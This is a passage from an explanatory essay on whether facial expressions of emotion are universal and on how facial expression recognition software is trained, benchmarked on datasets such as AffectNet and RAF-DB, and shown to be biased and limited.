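The gasping face partly supports Fridlund's view that facial displays signal intentions, since it does have a social meaning. But if such displays evolved to convey a fixed message, people in different places should agree on what it is. The Trobriand result is easier to explain if people learn at least part of the meaning from their culture.

### Whether naming a face is a fair test

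Defenders of universal expressions object that free labelling, which asks people to name the emotion in a face, measures vocabulary. The Dani did not have words for all six emotions, so they would have failed such a test, although they could point to the right photograph when they heard a story. Ekman expected languages to differ more in their emotion words than people differ in their expressions. He also dismissed the free-labelling results of E. Richard Sorenson, who had worked with him among the Fore, because Sorenson was a cinematographer who did not know the languages well.

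Jessica Tracy similarly says in an interview with Suttie (2017) that researchers who work with children, or with adults in small-scale societies, often have to use stories because these participants are not used to being asked to label a face. In a study published with Richard Robins in 2008, Tracy tested 39 Dioula adults in Burkina Faso and found that they matched emotion words to faces better than chance. Agreement was strong for happiness, moderate for surprise and disgust, and weak for anger and fear.

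Ekman's account also allows for some of the answers that critics count against him. He thought an observer may well read a face as "he is about to fight" without thinking of the word "angry", so a Himba man who says somebody is "looking" may still have recognized the emotion. But anthropologists have found that people in some societies assume they cannot know what is in another person's mind, so they may not look for a feeling behind the face at all. Sorenson reported that when Fore participants said something like "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", the researchers asked them for a word for a feeling instead. Counting only the answers that followed would hide how rarely people thought of emotions first.

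After Barrett wrote about her findings in the *New York Times* in 2014, Ekman and Keltner replied in *Darwin's Claim of Universals in Facial Expression Not Challenged* that such disagreements belong in scientific journals, although the Himba study did appear in one.

A fairer test would let people point to a face instead of naming an emotion, but would prevent them from succeeding by elimination or by telling good feelings from bad. Crivelli's team asked each of 68 young Trobrianders to find only one emotion, so they could not rule out words they had already used. Gendron's team had the Hadza choose sometimes between two unpleasant faces and sometimes between a pleasant face and an unpleasant one. Neither team found strong agreement, except sometimes for smiles.

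The older Fore results do not fit this pattern. In one version of the anger story, the other two photographs showed fear and sadness, so telling pleasant from unpleasant would not have helped, yet 87% of adults chose the scowl. They may have recognised anger, or the story's mention of a man about to fight may have led them to choose the face that looked most ready to fight. Unintended hints are also possible, though the Dani study makes them less likely. The disagreement between the 1971 data and the recent studies remains unexplained, and supporters of the view that Ekman's results were entirely due to his method have not provided enough evidence for it.

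Russell proposed "minimal universality" as a compromise. On this view, people everywhere can tell from a face roughly whether someone feels good or bad and how activated they are, but they rely on the situation and their own culture's concepts for anything more specific. Ekman agreed that universality is more than 0% and less than 100% but disliked treating it as a single quantity. In his view, the link between a face and an emotion is universal, while the words for the emotion, the events that cause it and the display rules vary across cultures.

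Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, recommend relying less on words. They argue that if the ability to read faces evolved because it was useful, researchers should measure what people do when they see a face. In one experiment, people judged whether faces on a screen seemed to move towards or away from them. They identified approaching faces faster when the faces looked angry, and withdrawing faces faster when the faces looked afraid. Adams and Weisbuch point out that participants still answered by choosing a label, so the result may partly reflect how people find words. Another study avoided labels by measuring how people ate or drank after seeing faces too briefly to notice them, but researchers had validated those faces by asking observers to name the emotions. Adams and Weisbuch also note that little research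 has tested whether people who look angry go on to act aggressively.

### The faces people have in mind

Reverse correlation is a way to work out what people think an emotion looks like from their answers about random faces. Most experiments instead use faces that researchers have chosen. Rachael Jack and Philippe Schyns at the University of Glasgow have developed the method for facial expressions.

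Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, used this method with 60 East Asian and 60 Western European participants. A program randomly chose a few action units, typically three, from a set of 41 and gave each one a random strength and timing. It then showed them in a short animation of a realistic face. The participant chose one of the six emotions and rated its intensity, or answered "other" if none matched the face. Each participant judged 2,400 animations.

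With three movements out of 41, any one movement appears in about 7% of the animations. Suppose a participant calls 200 of them happy. If pulling up the lip corners had nothing to do with her idea of happiness, it would appear in about 15 of the 200. If it appears in 120, it is clearly part of what she expects a happy face to do. Chen and colleagues measured the connection with mutual information:

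I(A; R) = Σ p(a, r) × log₂ [ p(a, r) / ( p(a) × p(r) ) ]

Here a is whether the movement was present, r is the participant's response, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. The result is zero when a and r are unrelated, and it is larger the more you can learn about one from the other. Repeating the calculation for each movement gives a model of the participant's idea of a happy face, and the same method works for the other emotions.

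Some of these ideas differed between the two groups. A program trained on the expectations of one culture could identify happiness, surprise and sadness from the expectations of the other, but not how intense they were. For anger, it could identify the intensity but not the emotion. It generally did worse on fear and disgust. East Asian participants recognised anger by a raised upper lip, which EMFACS assigns to disgust.

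In 2016 Jack and colleagues applied the method to many more emotion words, 30 in English and 52 in Chinese, with participants from the UK and China. This gave 62 facial models. Words with similar meanings often had different models, so people seem to expect several different faces within a category such as happiness. Jack's team then looked for what the models had in common and found that four basic patterns summarised all 62. Barrett and colleagues compare them with the six standard expressions:

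| Pattern | Closest standard expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Happiness |
| 2 | Fear and anger combined |
| 3 | Surprise |
| 4 | Disgust and anger combined |

These results partly support both sides. Two cultures shared the four patterns, which look a lot like parts of Ekman's set, and that would be surprising if expressions were pure convention. But there are four patterns rather than six, anger has no pattern of its own, and people expect much more detail within each category than a single standard face allows.

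These models describe what people believe, so this kind of study cannot show that happy people make the faces observers expect. People may have learned those beliefs from cartoons as easily as from other people's faces. Participants also still chose from a list of words, although they could choose "other" when no emotion fit an animation.

### Bodies and scenes

Outside the laboratory, observers almost never see a face without its surroundings. Russell describes a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James with raised brows and an open mouth, the expression expected for surprise. The full picture shows that he is looking up at the hoop, and few people who see it would think he is surprised.

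In experiments published in 2008, Hillel Aviezer and colleagues put the same posed faces onto different bodies to test how much the rest of the picture affects the emotion observers see. Observers usually saw a disgust face as disgusted when the body was holding something dirty, but most saw the same face as angry when the body had a raised fist. The effect was largest when the face resembled the standard face for the emotion the body suggested, as a disgust face resembles an anger face.

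Aviezer's team later used photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Observers who saw only the faces could not tell the winners from the losers, but those who saw only the bodies could. When the researchers swapped the winners' and losers' faces, observers' judgements matched the body. Because the players were reacting to real events that mattered to them, the result is more relevant to daily life than one about posed faces. But the photographs showed very strong emotion, and faces may be easier to read when feelings are milder.

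The tennis result is evidence against Russell's view as well as Ekman's. Russell had predicted that observers could at least tell from the face whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, and would use the context to identify the particular emotion. He now accepts that he was wrong, and that context outweighs the face even in judging pleasantness. He and Carroll had already shown that people read a fearful expression as anger when told that something infuriating had happened to the person.

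The situation can also change how people respond to a face, even when nobody asks them to label it. In one study, people played a game against a computer-generated character in which they could cooperate or compete. The character always used the same strategy, but in one version it smiled after cooperating and in another after competing. People cooperated less with the character that smiled after competing. They were reacting to when it smiled, which a researcher could not have learned by showing them a photograph of the smile.

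Defenders of basic emotion theory can accept much of this, because many of them now count posture as part of an emotional expression and would expect a body to change how people read a face. They would say that Aviezer's combinations are artificial, since an angry person's face and fists normally go together. That objection is reasonable, but the tennis players' expressions were natural, and observers could not read them from the faces alone.

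## How software learns to label expressions, and how well it does

Facial expression recognition (FER) software automates the observer's task of labelling expressions. Developers give a program thousands of photographs that people have labelled and adjust it until its labels match theirs. They then test it on labelled photographs that were not used in training, and call the share of matching labels its accuracy. Accuracy measures how well the program predicts annotators' choices, so its usefulness depends on how the annotators made them.

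### From photograph to label

The software first finds the face in an image and draws a rectangle around it. It then locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to straighten and crop the picture. Cropping makes faces easier to compare, but it also removes the body and the scene, which often determined the emotion that observers saw in Aviezer's experiments.

A neural network then converts the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a related task, such as locating landmarks, and train it further on labelled faces (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025, *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*). Most of these features have no plain meaning. Some systems use features that are easier to interpret, such as the 52 numbers that Google's MediaPipe software produces to describe facial movements.

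The final layer of the network combines the features into one score for each label on a fixed list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares:

p(label) = exp(score for that label) / (sum of exp(score) over all the labels)

The shares always add up to one. For the person reading small print, the result might look like this:

| Label | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 | 50% |
| Disgust | 1 | 18% |
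| Neutral | 1 | 18% |
| Sadness | 0 | 7% |
| Fear | −1 | 3% |
| Surprise | −1 | 3% |
| Happiness | −2 | 1% |

The software reports anger at 50%. If every score were lower by 5, the percentages would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A face that clearly resembles anger can therefore get the same output as a face that resembles none of the listed emotions but is slightly closer to anger than to the others.

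This final layer works like the forced-choice task in the classic observer studies. It has no label for concentration, so it must divide 100% among its seven labels even when a person is concentrating. "Neutral" fits only a blank face. According to Northeastern Global News, software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Those figures also add up to 100%, which left no room for any other expression.

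Developers can avoid the problem by scoring each label separately, with a formula called the sigmoid:

p(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

With the scores in the table, anger gets 88%. If every score were 5 lower, anger would get 5% and every other label would get less, so the software could answer "none of these". Developers can also add a label such as Amazon's UNKNOWN, or withhold any answer below a chosen confidence. But withholding works poorly with softmax, because a face that fits none of the labels can still get a high share for one of them.

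Training makes high shares more likely. For each photograph, the penalty is usually −ln(p), where p is the share that the program gave to the annotator's label. The penalty is 0.69 for a share of 50% and 0.11 for a share of 90%, so the program lowers its penalty by moving towards 100%, even on photographs that annotators would have disagreed about.

### Where the labels come from

Psychologists were collecting photographs of faces labeled with emotion words long before anyone needed them for software. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* argues that this made the psychology of expression highly compatible with machine learning, which also needs labeled pictures.

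The early datasets consist of posed faces. For JAFFE, created in 1998, ten Japanese women performed six expressions on request. People in the Cohn-Kanade dataset also posed on request, and *RAF-AU Database* (2020) points out that the Cohn-Kanade labels record the expression requested, which may not be the one the person made. For CK+, an extended version with 123 people, researchers checked the labels against FACS codes and kept those that fitted the standard configurations. A program trained on CK+ therefore learns mainly from faces that fit Ekman's theory.

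Posed collections were small, and most of the people in them faced the camera under good lighting. In the 2010s researchers turned to the web, where they could find far more faces. The table shows how they made three of the most widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled pictures | Where they came from | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | 35,887 | Google image searches for 184 emotion-related keywords | The keyword supplied the label, and people removed pictures that did not fit |
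| RAF-DB | 29,672 | Flickr | 315 annotators, with about 40 labels for each picture |
| AffectNet | About 450,000 | Google, Bing and Yahoo searches for 1,250 keywords in six languages | 12 annotators, with one label for most pictures |

The details for FER2013 and AffectNet come from *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017), and those for RAF-DB from *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019).

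Keyword searches affect which faces end up in a dataset. A search for "angry man" finds pictures that somebody has described as angry, so the results are likely to show the scowl people expect and much less likely to include an angry person with a still face. RAF-DB's annotators also took a one-hour tutorial on emotion, which probably raised their agreement by teaching them the same conventions.

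As well as eight expression labels, AffectNet's annotators could choose "none", "uncertain" or "no face", which most software cannot do. Software is rarely trained on these answers. Many researchers use a smaller version of AffectNet, which contains only the 291,651 of 420,299 labelled pictures that have one of the eight expression labels. A program trained on this version gets no examples of faces whose expressions the annotator could not name.

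Software has also supplied some of the labels. Besides the pictures that people labelled, AffectNet includes about 550,000 labelled by a program that learned from the human annotations, according to *Facial Expression Editing with Continuous Emotion Labels* (2020). For EmotioNet, a collection of a million web pictures, a program detected action units and a rule assigned emotion labels based on them. For example, any face with AUs 1, 2, 12 and 25 was labelled "happily surprised". The program's action unit detections were about 80% accurate on the pictures that experts had also coded.

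A few laboratory datasets include participants' own reports of how they felt, but they are far smaller than the web collections. DEAP has 32 people, who watched and rated music videos, and RECOLA has 46, who took part in video calls.

### What disagreement does to an accuracy score

The label a picture gets can depend on how many people are asked. For FER+, a later relabelling of FER2013, ten people chose one of eight labels for each picture. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) treated the majority answer as correct and tested how often a smaller group would have reached it. On 10,000 random pictures, three people reached the same answer 46% of the time, five people about 67% and seven people more than 80%.

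Suppose that of ten annotators who see a photograph, six call it angry, three disgusted and one neutral, and that the dataset keeps the answer of one of them at random. A program that always answers "angry" will match the label 60% of the time, and no program can do better without knowing which annotator labelled the picture. For a whole dataset,

highest expected accuracy = average over all pictures of the share of annotators who chose the most popular label

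If half the pictures are clear, with 95% of annotators choosing the same label, and the other half are ambiguous, with 55% doing so, the highest expected accuracy is 75%.

A human annotator would usually score lower than this. On the photograph above, another person who chose each label with the same probabilities would match the recorded label with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, against 0.60 for the program. A program can therefore beat people on a benchmark by always giving the label most people would choose for each photograph, without noticing anything in a face that people miss.

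The same reasoning applies to AffectNet. Mollahosseini's team had two people label 36,000 of the pictures, and they chose the same category for 60.7%. To estimate what this means for software, assume that each picture has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability q, and that mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the ten other options. Then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)² / 10

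An agreement of 0.607 gives q ≈ 0.78, so a program that always gave the right answer would match the labels only about 78% of the time. A published score of 67% on AffectNet is about 11 points below that limit. The estimate is rough because, if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, a program can learn those mistakes and score higher. A face that annotators cannot agree about may also have no single right answer.

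With many annotators per picture, as in RAF-DB, chance affects the label less, but a majority vote can hide disagreement. If 21 annotators choose fear and 19 choose surprise, the label is fear, and a program that answers surprise is counted as wrong although almost half the annotators agree with it. Developers can instead keep the proportions and train the program to predict 53% fear and 47% surprise. The ten answers per picture in FER+ were intended for this use.

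Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding labels, but the figure then means less. For a collection of video clips, *MAFW* (2022) used an algorithm that estimated the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. The researchers kept at least five labels from the more reliable annotators for each category and reported a consistency of 0.823 for those labels. Such an algorithm rates annotators who often disagree with the others as unreliable, so the 0.823 is partly a result of dropping their labels.

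### Benchmark scores, and what happens on other datasets

Programs score highest on posed faces. By 2017 one had reached 93.2% accuracy on CK+, and Janssens and colleagues cite a best result of 96.8% for recent FER models. Scores on web pictures vary much more. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) retrained three leading programs and tested each on the dataset it had learned from. POSTER++ did best, with 92% on RAF-DB, 73% on ExpW (a set of 91,793 Google pictures) and 67% on AffectNet.

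A program can have high accuracy while doing badly on rare expressions. Of RAF-DB's 3,068 test pictures, 1,185 are labeled happy and only 74 fearful. A program that answered "happy" every time would be 39% accurate. Macro F1 corrects for this by calculating F1, the combined measure described earlier for action units, for each label and averaging the results. The always-happy program would score 0.56 for happiness and zero for the six other labels, an average of 0.08. On ExpW, POSTER++ had an accuracy of 73% but a macro F1 of only 0.50.

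Jamróz and colleagues then tested each program on the two datasets it had not learned from. The table gives accuracy for POSTER++, with macro F1 in brackets.

| Learned from | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% (0.67) | 75% (0.63) | 54% (0.39) |
| RAF-DB | 49% (0.47) | 92% (0.87) | 52% (0.39) |
| ExpW | 42% (0.36) | 77% (0.59) | 73% (0.50) |

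The most accurate program on each test was the one trained on the same dataset. The accuracy of the program trained on RAF-DB fell from 92% on that dataset to 49% on AffectNet, although the list of emotions was the same. A company considering the program could tell little from the 92% score about how well it would label customers' faces.

Jamróz's team write that any change of dataset lowers the scores, but in their results the programs trained on AffectNet and ExpW were more accurate on RAF-DB than on their own datasets. This is most likely because RAF-DB is an easier test, with many happy faces and about 40 people labelling each image. Some of the fall from 92% to 49% is therefore due to AffectNet being a harder test. It is fairer to compare programs on the same test. On AffectNet, the program trained on AffectNet scored 67% and the one trained on RAF-DB scored 49%, a gap of 18 points.

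Different labelling conventions probably explain part of this gap. The program trained on RAF-DB most often confused surprise with fear on AffectNet, the same pair that the Fore confused in Ekman's studies. The program trained on ExpW, which has many neutral pictures, labelled too many AffectNet faces neutral. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for an emotion differs between datasets. Yet they begin their paper by arguing that expressions are universally recognised and that this makes FER effective across populations.

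### Posed and spontaneous faces

In 2020 Damien Dupré, Eva Krumhuber and two colleagues compared eight commercial programs with human observers on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions. The programs identified the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of the videos, and people did better overall. The two best programs came close to human observers on posed faces, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones. All eight products are now out of date, but the gap between posed and spontaneous faces could persist in newer software that learns mainly from posed pictures.

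Researchers often describe web datasets as "in the wild", which suggests that the expressions are spontaneous. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked 381 pictures from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of the RAF-DB pictures to be posed.

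Those percentages depend on some doubtful rules. Khan and Stinson counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, a test that the research on Duchenne smiles does not support. For other expressions they looked for a recognisable actor, a plain background, or a person looking straight into the camera under bright artificial light. These are better clues, though they would miss a posed expression in a casual outdoor snapshot. They also gave rare and common expressions equal weight in their sample, so the figures do not describe the datasets as a whole. The audit still shows that many of the faces are not spontaneous, since film stills and studio portraits are easy to recognise.

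### Race

In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested two commercial programs on portraits of about 400 professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++, a Chinese company's service, rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's program rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles widened. The portraits were a small and unusual sample, and the study compared only two groups.

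Khan and Stinson later tested two research programs, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 pictures that observers sorted into seven racial groups. They took up to 50 pictures for each combination of racial group and predicted emotion. They then counted how many of the people labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were actually smiling or had a neutral face.

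| Observed race | Smiling, among faces with a negative label | Neutral, among faces with a negative label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The share of faces that were smiling differed from that of white faces by a statistically significant amount for every group in the table except Latino. The share that were neutral differed significantly for every group in the table, and also for Middle Eastern faces, 51.4% of which were neutral.

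Khan and Stinson conclude that the programs were more likely to give people who were not white a negative label even when they were smiling. Their percentages are the share of people with a negative label who were smiling, P(smiling | negative label), so they do not directly measure the share of smiling people who were given a negative label, P(negative label | smiling). These are as easy to confuse as the two probabilities about anger and scowling.

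Even when a program treats two racial groups identically, the share of its negative labels that go to smiling people can differ between them. Suppose a program gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 20% of other faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 500 smile, it gives negative labels to 25 smiling people and 100 others, so 20% of the people with negative labels are smiling. In a group of 1,000 where 700 smile, it gives them to 35 smiling people and 60 others, so the share is 37%. The difference comes entirely from how often people smiled in the pictures.

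Khan and Stinson's result is therefore a warning sign, not a measured difference in error rates. It agrees with Rhue's finding for Face++, which controlled for how much people smiled, and the training data are a plausible cause. Only 4% of the pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin. *THIN* (2020) reports that RAF-DB is 77% Caucasian, 15% Asian and 8% African-American. Human annotators may also have passed on their own biases, since other studies have found that people judge faces more negatively when they see the person as belonging to another race. Khan and Stinson had too few dark-skinned people in their sample to test for this.

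### Scoring software against people's own reports

All the benchmark scores above measure how well software matches annotators' labels or the expressions people were told to pose. Janssens and colleagues compared software with what people reported about themselves. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head, which followed a script and sometimes interrupted, left out information, said too much or made an irrelevant remark. After replying to each thing the robot said, participants pressed a button to show whether they had noticed a mistake.

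The team cut the recordings into 2,600 short exchanges, of which participants had marked 27.2% as containing a mistake. They trained programs to detect those exchanges from the participant's face, but the programs did barely better than chance. The same approach did recognise confusion in 139 short clips from a GIF website, but the team had chosen those clips for their clear expressions.

People who watched the robot conversations did not do much better, catching only about half of the mistakes. Janssens and colleagues conclude that participants often noticed a mistake without showing it. If so, a better program would not solve the problem, because there would be nothing on the face to detect. A benchmark of clear expressions misses this difficulty because it leaves out people who show nothing.

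Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. Like older FER software, they use softmax, but over a vocabulary of many thousands of word fragments, so they can answer "concentrating" or "I can't tell". A test that makes them choose one of seven words removes that advantage. If the pictures come from AffectNet or RAF-DB, the score still measures agreement with annotators. To find out whether such a model can tell what people feel, researchers would have to compare its answers with reports from the people in the pictures, as Janssens's team did with conversations.

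### Why high accuracy cannot show that the categories are real

Even if a program can sort faces into six emotions with 92% accuracy, the six emotions may not exist as distinct kinds, because a program can learn to reproduce a division that people have imposed. If someone labels everyone above 175 cm "tall" and everyone else "short", a program with access to people's heights will learn to sort them almost perfectly, although there is no gap in human height at 175 cm and a different cut-off would have worked as well.

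Accuracy also does not show that each category has a typical face that people actually make. Barrett (2017) compares the pattern a classifier learns to the average American family, which has 3.14 members although no real family does. The pattern helps sort cases but need not match any of them. Barrett was writing about patterns of brain activity, which differ between studies of the same emotion even when each classifier is accurate. Jamróz's results show something similar for faces, where a program trained to recognize emotions in one dataset did much worse on another.

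Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, tested whether accurate classification shows that emotion categories are real. They used three datasets, none of them about faces. They first trained a classifier on data with emotion labels (supervised learning), then gave similar data to programs that look for groups without labels (unsupervised learning). If the emotion categories are natural divisions in the data, the groups should resemble them.

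| Data | Labels | Accuracy with labels | Groups found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people imagining scenes | Happiness, sadness, fear | 46% (guessing: 33%) | One to three per person, with the emotions mixed |
| Heart measurements from 46 people in daily life | Each person's three most common emotion words | 47% (above chance) | A different number for each person, with the words mixed |
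| Viewers' ratings of film clips on 14 scales, such as pleasantness | Nine emotion words | 47% (guessing: 11%) | Three, with the words mixed |

The classifiers did better than chance every time, so the data contained some information about the labels. But the groups did not match the labels in any of the three cases. For eight of the 16 people in the brain study, the program found no division in the data. In the film data, one group combined clips that viewers had linked to adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire.

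Azari and colleagues point out that the mismatch does not disprove the categories. Emotions might be real and distinct even if the measurements are too noisy or sparse to reveal the groups. Similarly, a program sorting unlabelled holiday photographs of dogs and cats might group them by beach and forest, but that would not mean dogs and cats are the same kind of animal. To test whether noise could explain the mismatch in the brain data, the team made artificial scans with known categories and found that their method could detect them even through heavy noise. This result is reassuring only if real emotions, supposing they are distinct, differ in roughly the way the artificial categories did. The team describe their paper as a proof of concept, not as evidence for a particular theory.

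Le Mau's study of actors gave a similar result for faces. Barrett worked on that study, on Azari's, and on *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Westlin's team reanalysed brain data from a study that had linked particular patterns to 34 emotion categories. With fewer assumptions built into the analysis, they did not find those links, and the patterns varied a great deal between people.

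In 2026 Barrett and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies from both sides of the dispute over emotion in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to InternetUA, they found that each side's models reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had given them, so the models could not settle which side was right. Barrett's group recommends testing the same varied data, including voice, words and context, under competing theories.

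This criticism of using accuracy as proof is sound, and it applies to Barrett's own side too. Classifiers still provide evidence, though, because no program could predict labels from faces above chance if the two were unrelated. A program's accuracy on new people and in new places is evidence of how strong the relation is. If annotators supplied the labels, the evidence is about how faces relate to the annotators' labels, and it is about feelings only if the people shown labeled their own.

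The case for distinct emotions is stronger when it rests on people's own reports of what they feel. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* reanalysed a study in which a program used physical signals in the face to predict the emotion words that people chose for themselves. It tested whether the program had detected only how pleasant and how activated people felt. Those two scales explained only 13% of the variation in the program's output, compared with more than 80% of the variation in people's own emotion ratings. The researchers conclude that the face carries information about specific emotions that the two scales do not capture.

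The low 13% figure is not decisive by itself, because random errors in a program's output would also be hard to explain with any scale. The result still counts against the strongest form of Russell's view, that a face shows little beyond pleasantness and activation. It does not show that emotions have sharp boundaries or that each has the expression Ekman assigned to it, because a program can use any pattern that helps it predict the words, including patterns no theory mentions.

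## Replacements for the six categories

Software that sorts faces into six emotions has no label for concentration or for a mix of pleasure and surprise. Researchers have proposed several replacements. The table shows the output each might give for the website reader who lowers their brows while reading small print.

| Approach | Possible output | What it adds | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
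| Compound emotions | "Angrily disgusted" | Mixtures of two emotions | Whether the reader feels either of them |
| Valence and arousal | Valence −0.8, arousal +0.4, on scales from −2 to 2 | Degrees, without sharp boundaries | Whether the reader finds the page unpleasant |
| Many categories | Concentration 45%, doubt 20%, anger 10% | Words for more states | Whether the reader is concentrating |
| Action units only | Slight AU4 and AU7 | No claim about feelings | Why the brows went down |
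| Face plus context | "Reading closely" | Evidence about the likely cause | Whether this reader is typical |

### Compound emotions

In 2014 Shichuan Du, Yong Tao and Aleix Martinez of Ohio State University photographed 230 people posing 21 expressions. Six were the standard emotions, and the other 15 were compounds such as "happily surprised" and "angrily disgusted". A compound face mostly combined movements from its two component emotions. The happily surprised face, for example, had the raised brows of surprise and the pulled-up lip corners of happiness.

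Compound labels are useful when observers disagree because a face contains parts of two expressions. In his dissertation, *Mapping the passions*, the psychologist Alan Cowen (2019) gives the example of two people looking at the same face, one of whom sees 55% anger and 45% sadness while the other sees 45% anger and 55% sadness. If each must choose one word, they appear to disagree, although they see nearly the same thing.

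But a split vote can also mean that some observers are wrong, and a compound label hides that possibility. The compounds also combine only the six original emotions, so none of them can represent "concentrating". Because Du's participants were posing, the study shows how people act out mixed emotions, not what their faces do when they feel them.

### Valence and arousal

Many developers replace labels with scales of pleasantness (valence) and activation (arousal). A program can then distinguish a faint smile from a broad one without having to label either as contentment or joy. AffectNet, the large web collection, includes ratings on both scales.

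Two scales can lose distinctions that matter. Huo and Ge (2025), in *VAD-Net*, place anger at −2 for valence and 1.2 for arousal, and disgust at −1.8 and 1.2. The distance between them is only 0.2, on scales that are four points long. Huo and Ge add a third scale, dominance, which is how much in control a person feels. With anger at −1 and disgust at 1 on that scale, the distance becomes

√(0.2² + 0² + 2²) ≈ 2.0

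Dominance is also the hardest of the three to judge. Huo and Ge acknowledge that a picture of a face may not show a person's real social status.

Huo and Ge built their dataset by training annotators to rate 48-by-48-pixel greyscale pictures from FER2013. The annotators gave each face a whole number from −2 to 2 on each scale. Huo and Ge left out pictures whose ratings were not consistent enough, which left 18,262. They conclude that the people in these web pictures were, overall, not very positive but fairly excited and energetic, though the ratings show only how the faces looked to the annotators. They intend the system for online teaching, where a teacher would use its output to judge how students feel.

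Suppose five annotators rate the valence of the website reader's face as −1, −1, −1, −1 and 0, which averages −0.8. If the program also answers −0.8, its measured error is zero. But the reader is enjoying the article and would have answered +1, so the program is wrong about the reader's state by 1.8 points. A scale with a hundred steps would not reveal this error. Detecting it requires a record of the reader's own state, such as a self-report, and self-reports have the weaknesses described earlier.

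The choice between categories and scales may matter less than developers suppose. In *Facial expressions elicit multiplexed perceptions of emotion categories and dimensions*, researchers modelled the facial movements that lead observers to see particular emotions and those that lead them to see particular levels of valence and arousal. The two sets matched roughly where the meanings of the emotion words would predict. Observers apparently get both kinds of information from the same movements, so switching a program's output between categories and scales does not give it any new evidence about the person.

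### Maps with dozens of categories

Cowen and Dacher Keltner, the defender of basic emotion theory, instead use many more emotion words. In their 2017 study, people reported what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos, using 34 emotion categories such as amusement and awe. Cowen and Keltner needed at least 27 separate patterns to explain the ratings that people reliably repeated for the same videos, with gradual transitions between many of the patterns.

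They also tested whether scales could replace the words. Ratings on the 34 categories captured most of the information in 14 scales, including valence, arousal and safety, but the scale ratings left out much of the information in the category ratings. For instance, two videos might be equally pleasant and exciting, while one produces awe and the other amusement.

Barrett and three colleagues argued in a 2018 commentary that the study's statistical method, canonical correlation analysis, tests how well the ratings fit categories that the researchers had chosen in advance. They recommended a more conventional method that keeps only dimensions involving more than one rated item. Cowen and Keltner replied in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018) that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data. They added that the conventional rule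 would miss a category such as awe if people reported it reliably but differently from every other category.

Cowen and Keltner are right that nothing in their method fixed the answer at 27. But Barrett's group is right that the researchers' choices shaped the result, because analysing ratings of 34 words cannot reveal a feeling that the list has no word for. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* adds a reason for caution. It found that a few dimensions were enough to describe emotions provoked by stories, videos and real events. It suggests that people can give very varied ratings even though the underlying experience is fairly simple, which is close to Russell's idea of core affect.

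In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) raises a further objection that adding categories does not answer. She asks how many meanings one facial configuration can have, and how many configurations one emotion can have, before it stops making sense to speak of a typical expression. A list of 28 emotions could have the same problem as a list of six if people in awe make the awe face as rarely as frightened people make the fear face.

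Larger lists describe observers' impressions better. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* compared what people in six countries saw in faces and found 28 patterns of movement with distinct meanings. Twelve, including those for boredom and concentration, which the six-emotion model leaves out, had directly matching meanings in all six countries. Four more had very similar meanings, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. Another five, including confusion, were consistent everywhere but not statistically significant in Ethiopia.

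### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

Cowen, Keltner and several Google researchers published the largest study of this kind in *Nature*. They asked whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations, rather than what people see in a face. They used six million public YouTube videos from 144 countries, grouped into 12 regions.

The team first needed a program to label the expressions. English speakers in India watched 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, and chose emotion labels for a highlighted face. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains that the annotators received no training, definitions or examples because the team wanted an average person's impression. A neural network then learned to predict their labels from the face and how it moved during the clip. The team kept the 16 expressions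 that the network recognised best on a separate set of pictures, including amusement, awe, concentration, doubt, pain and triumph.

The annotators made 273,599 ratings, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. That is an average of fewer than 1.5 per clip, so for many clips the network learned from one person's rating.

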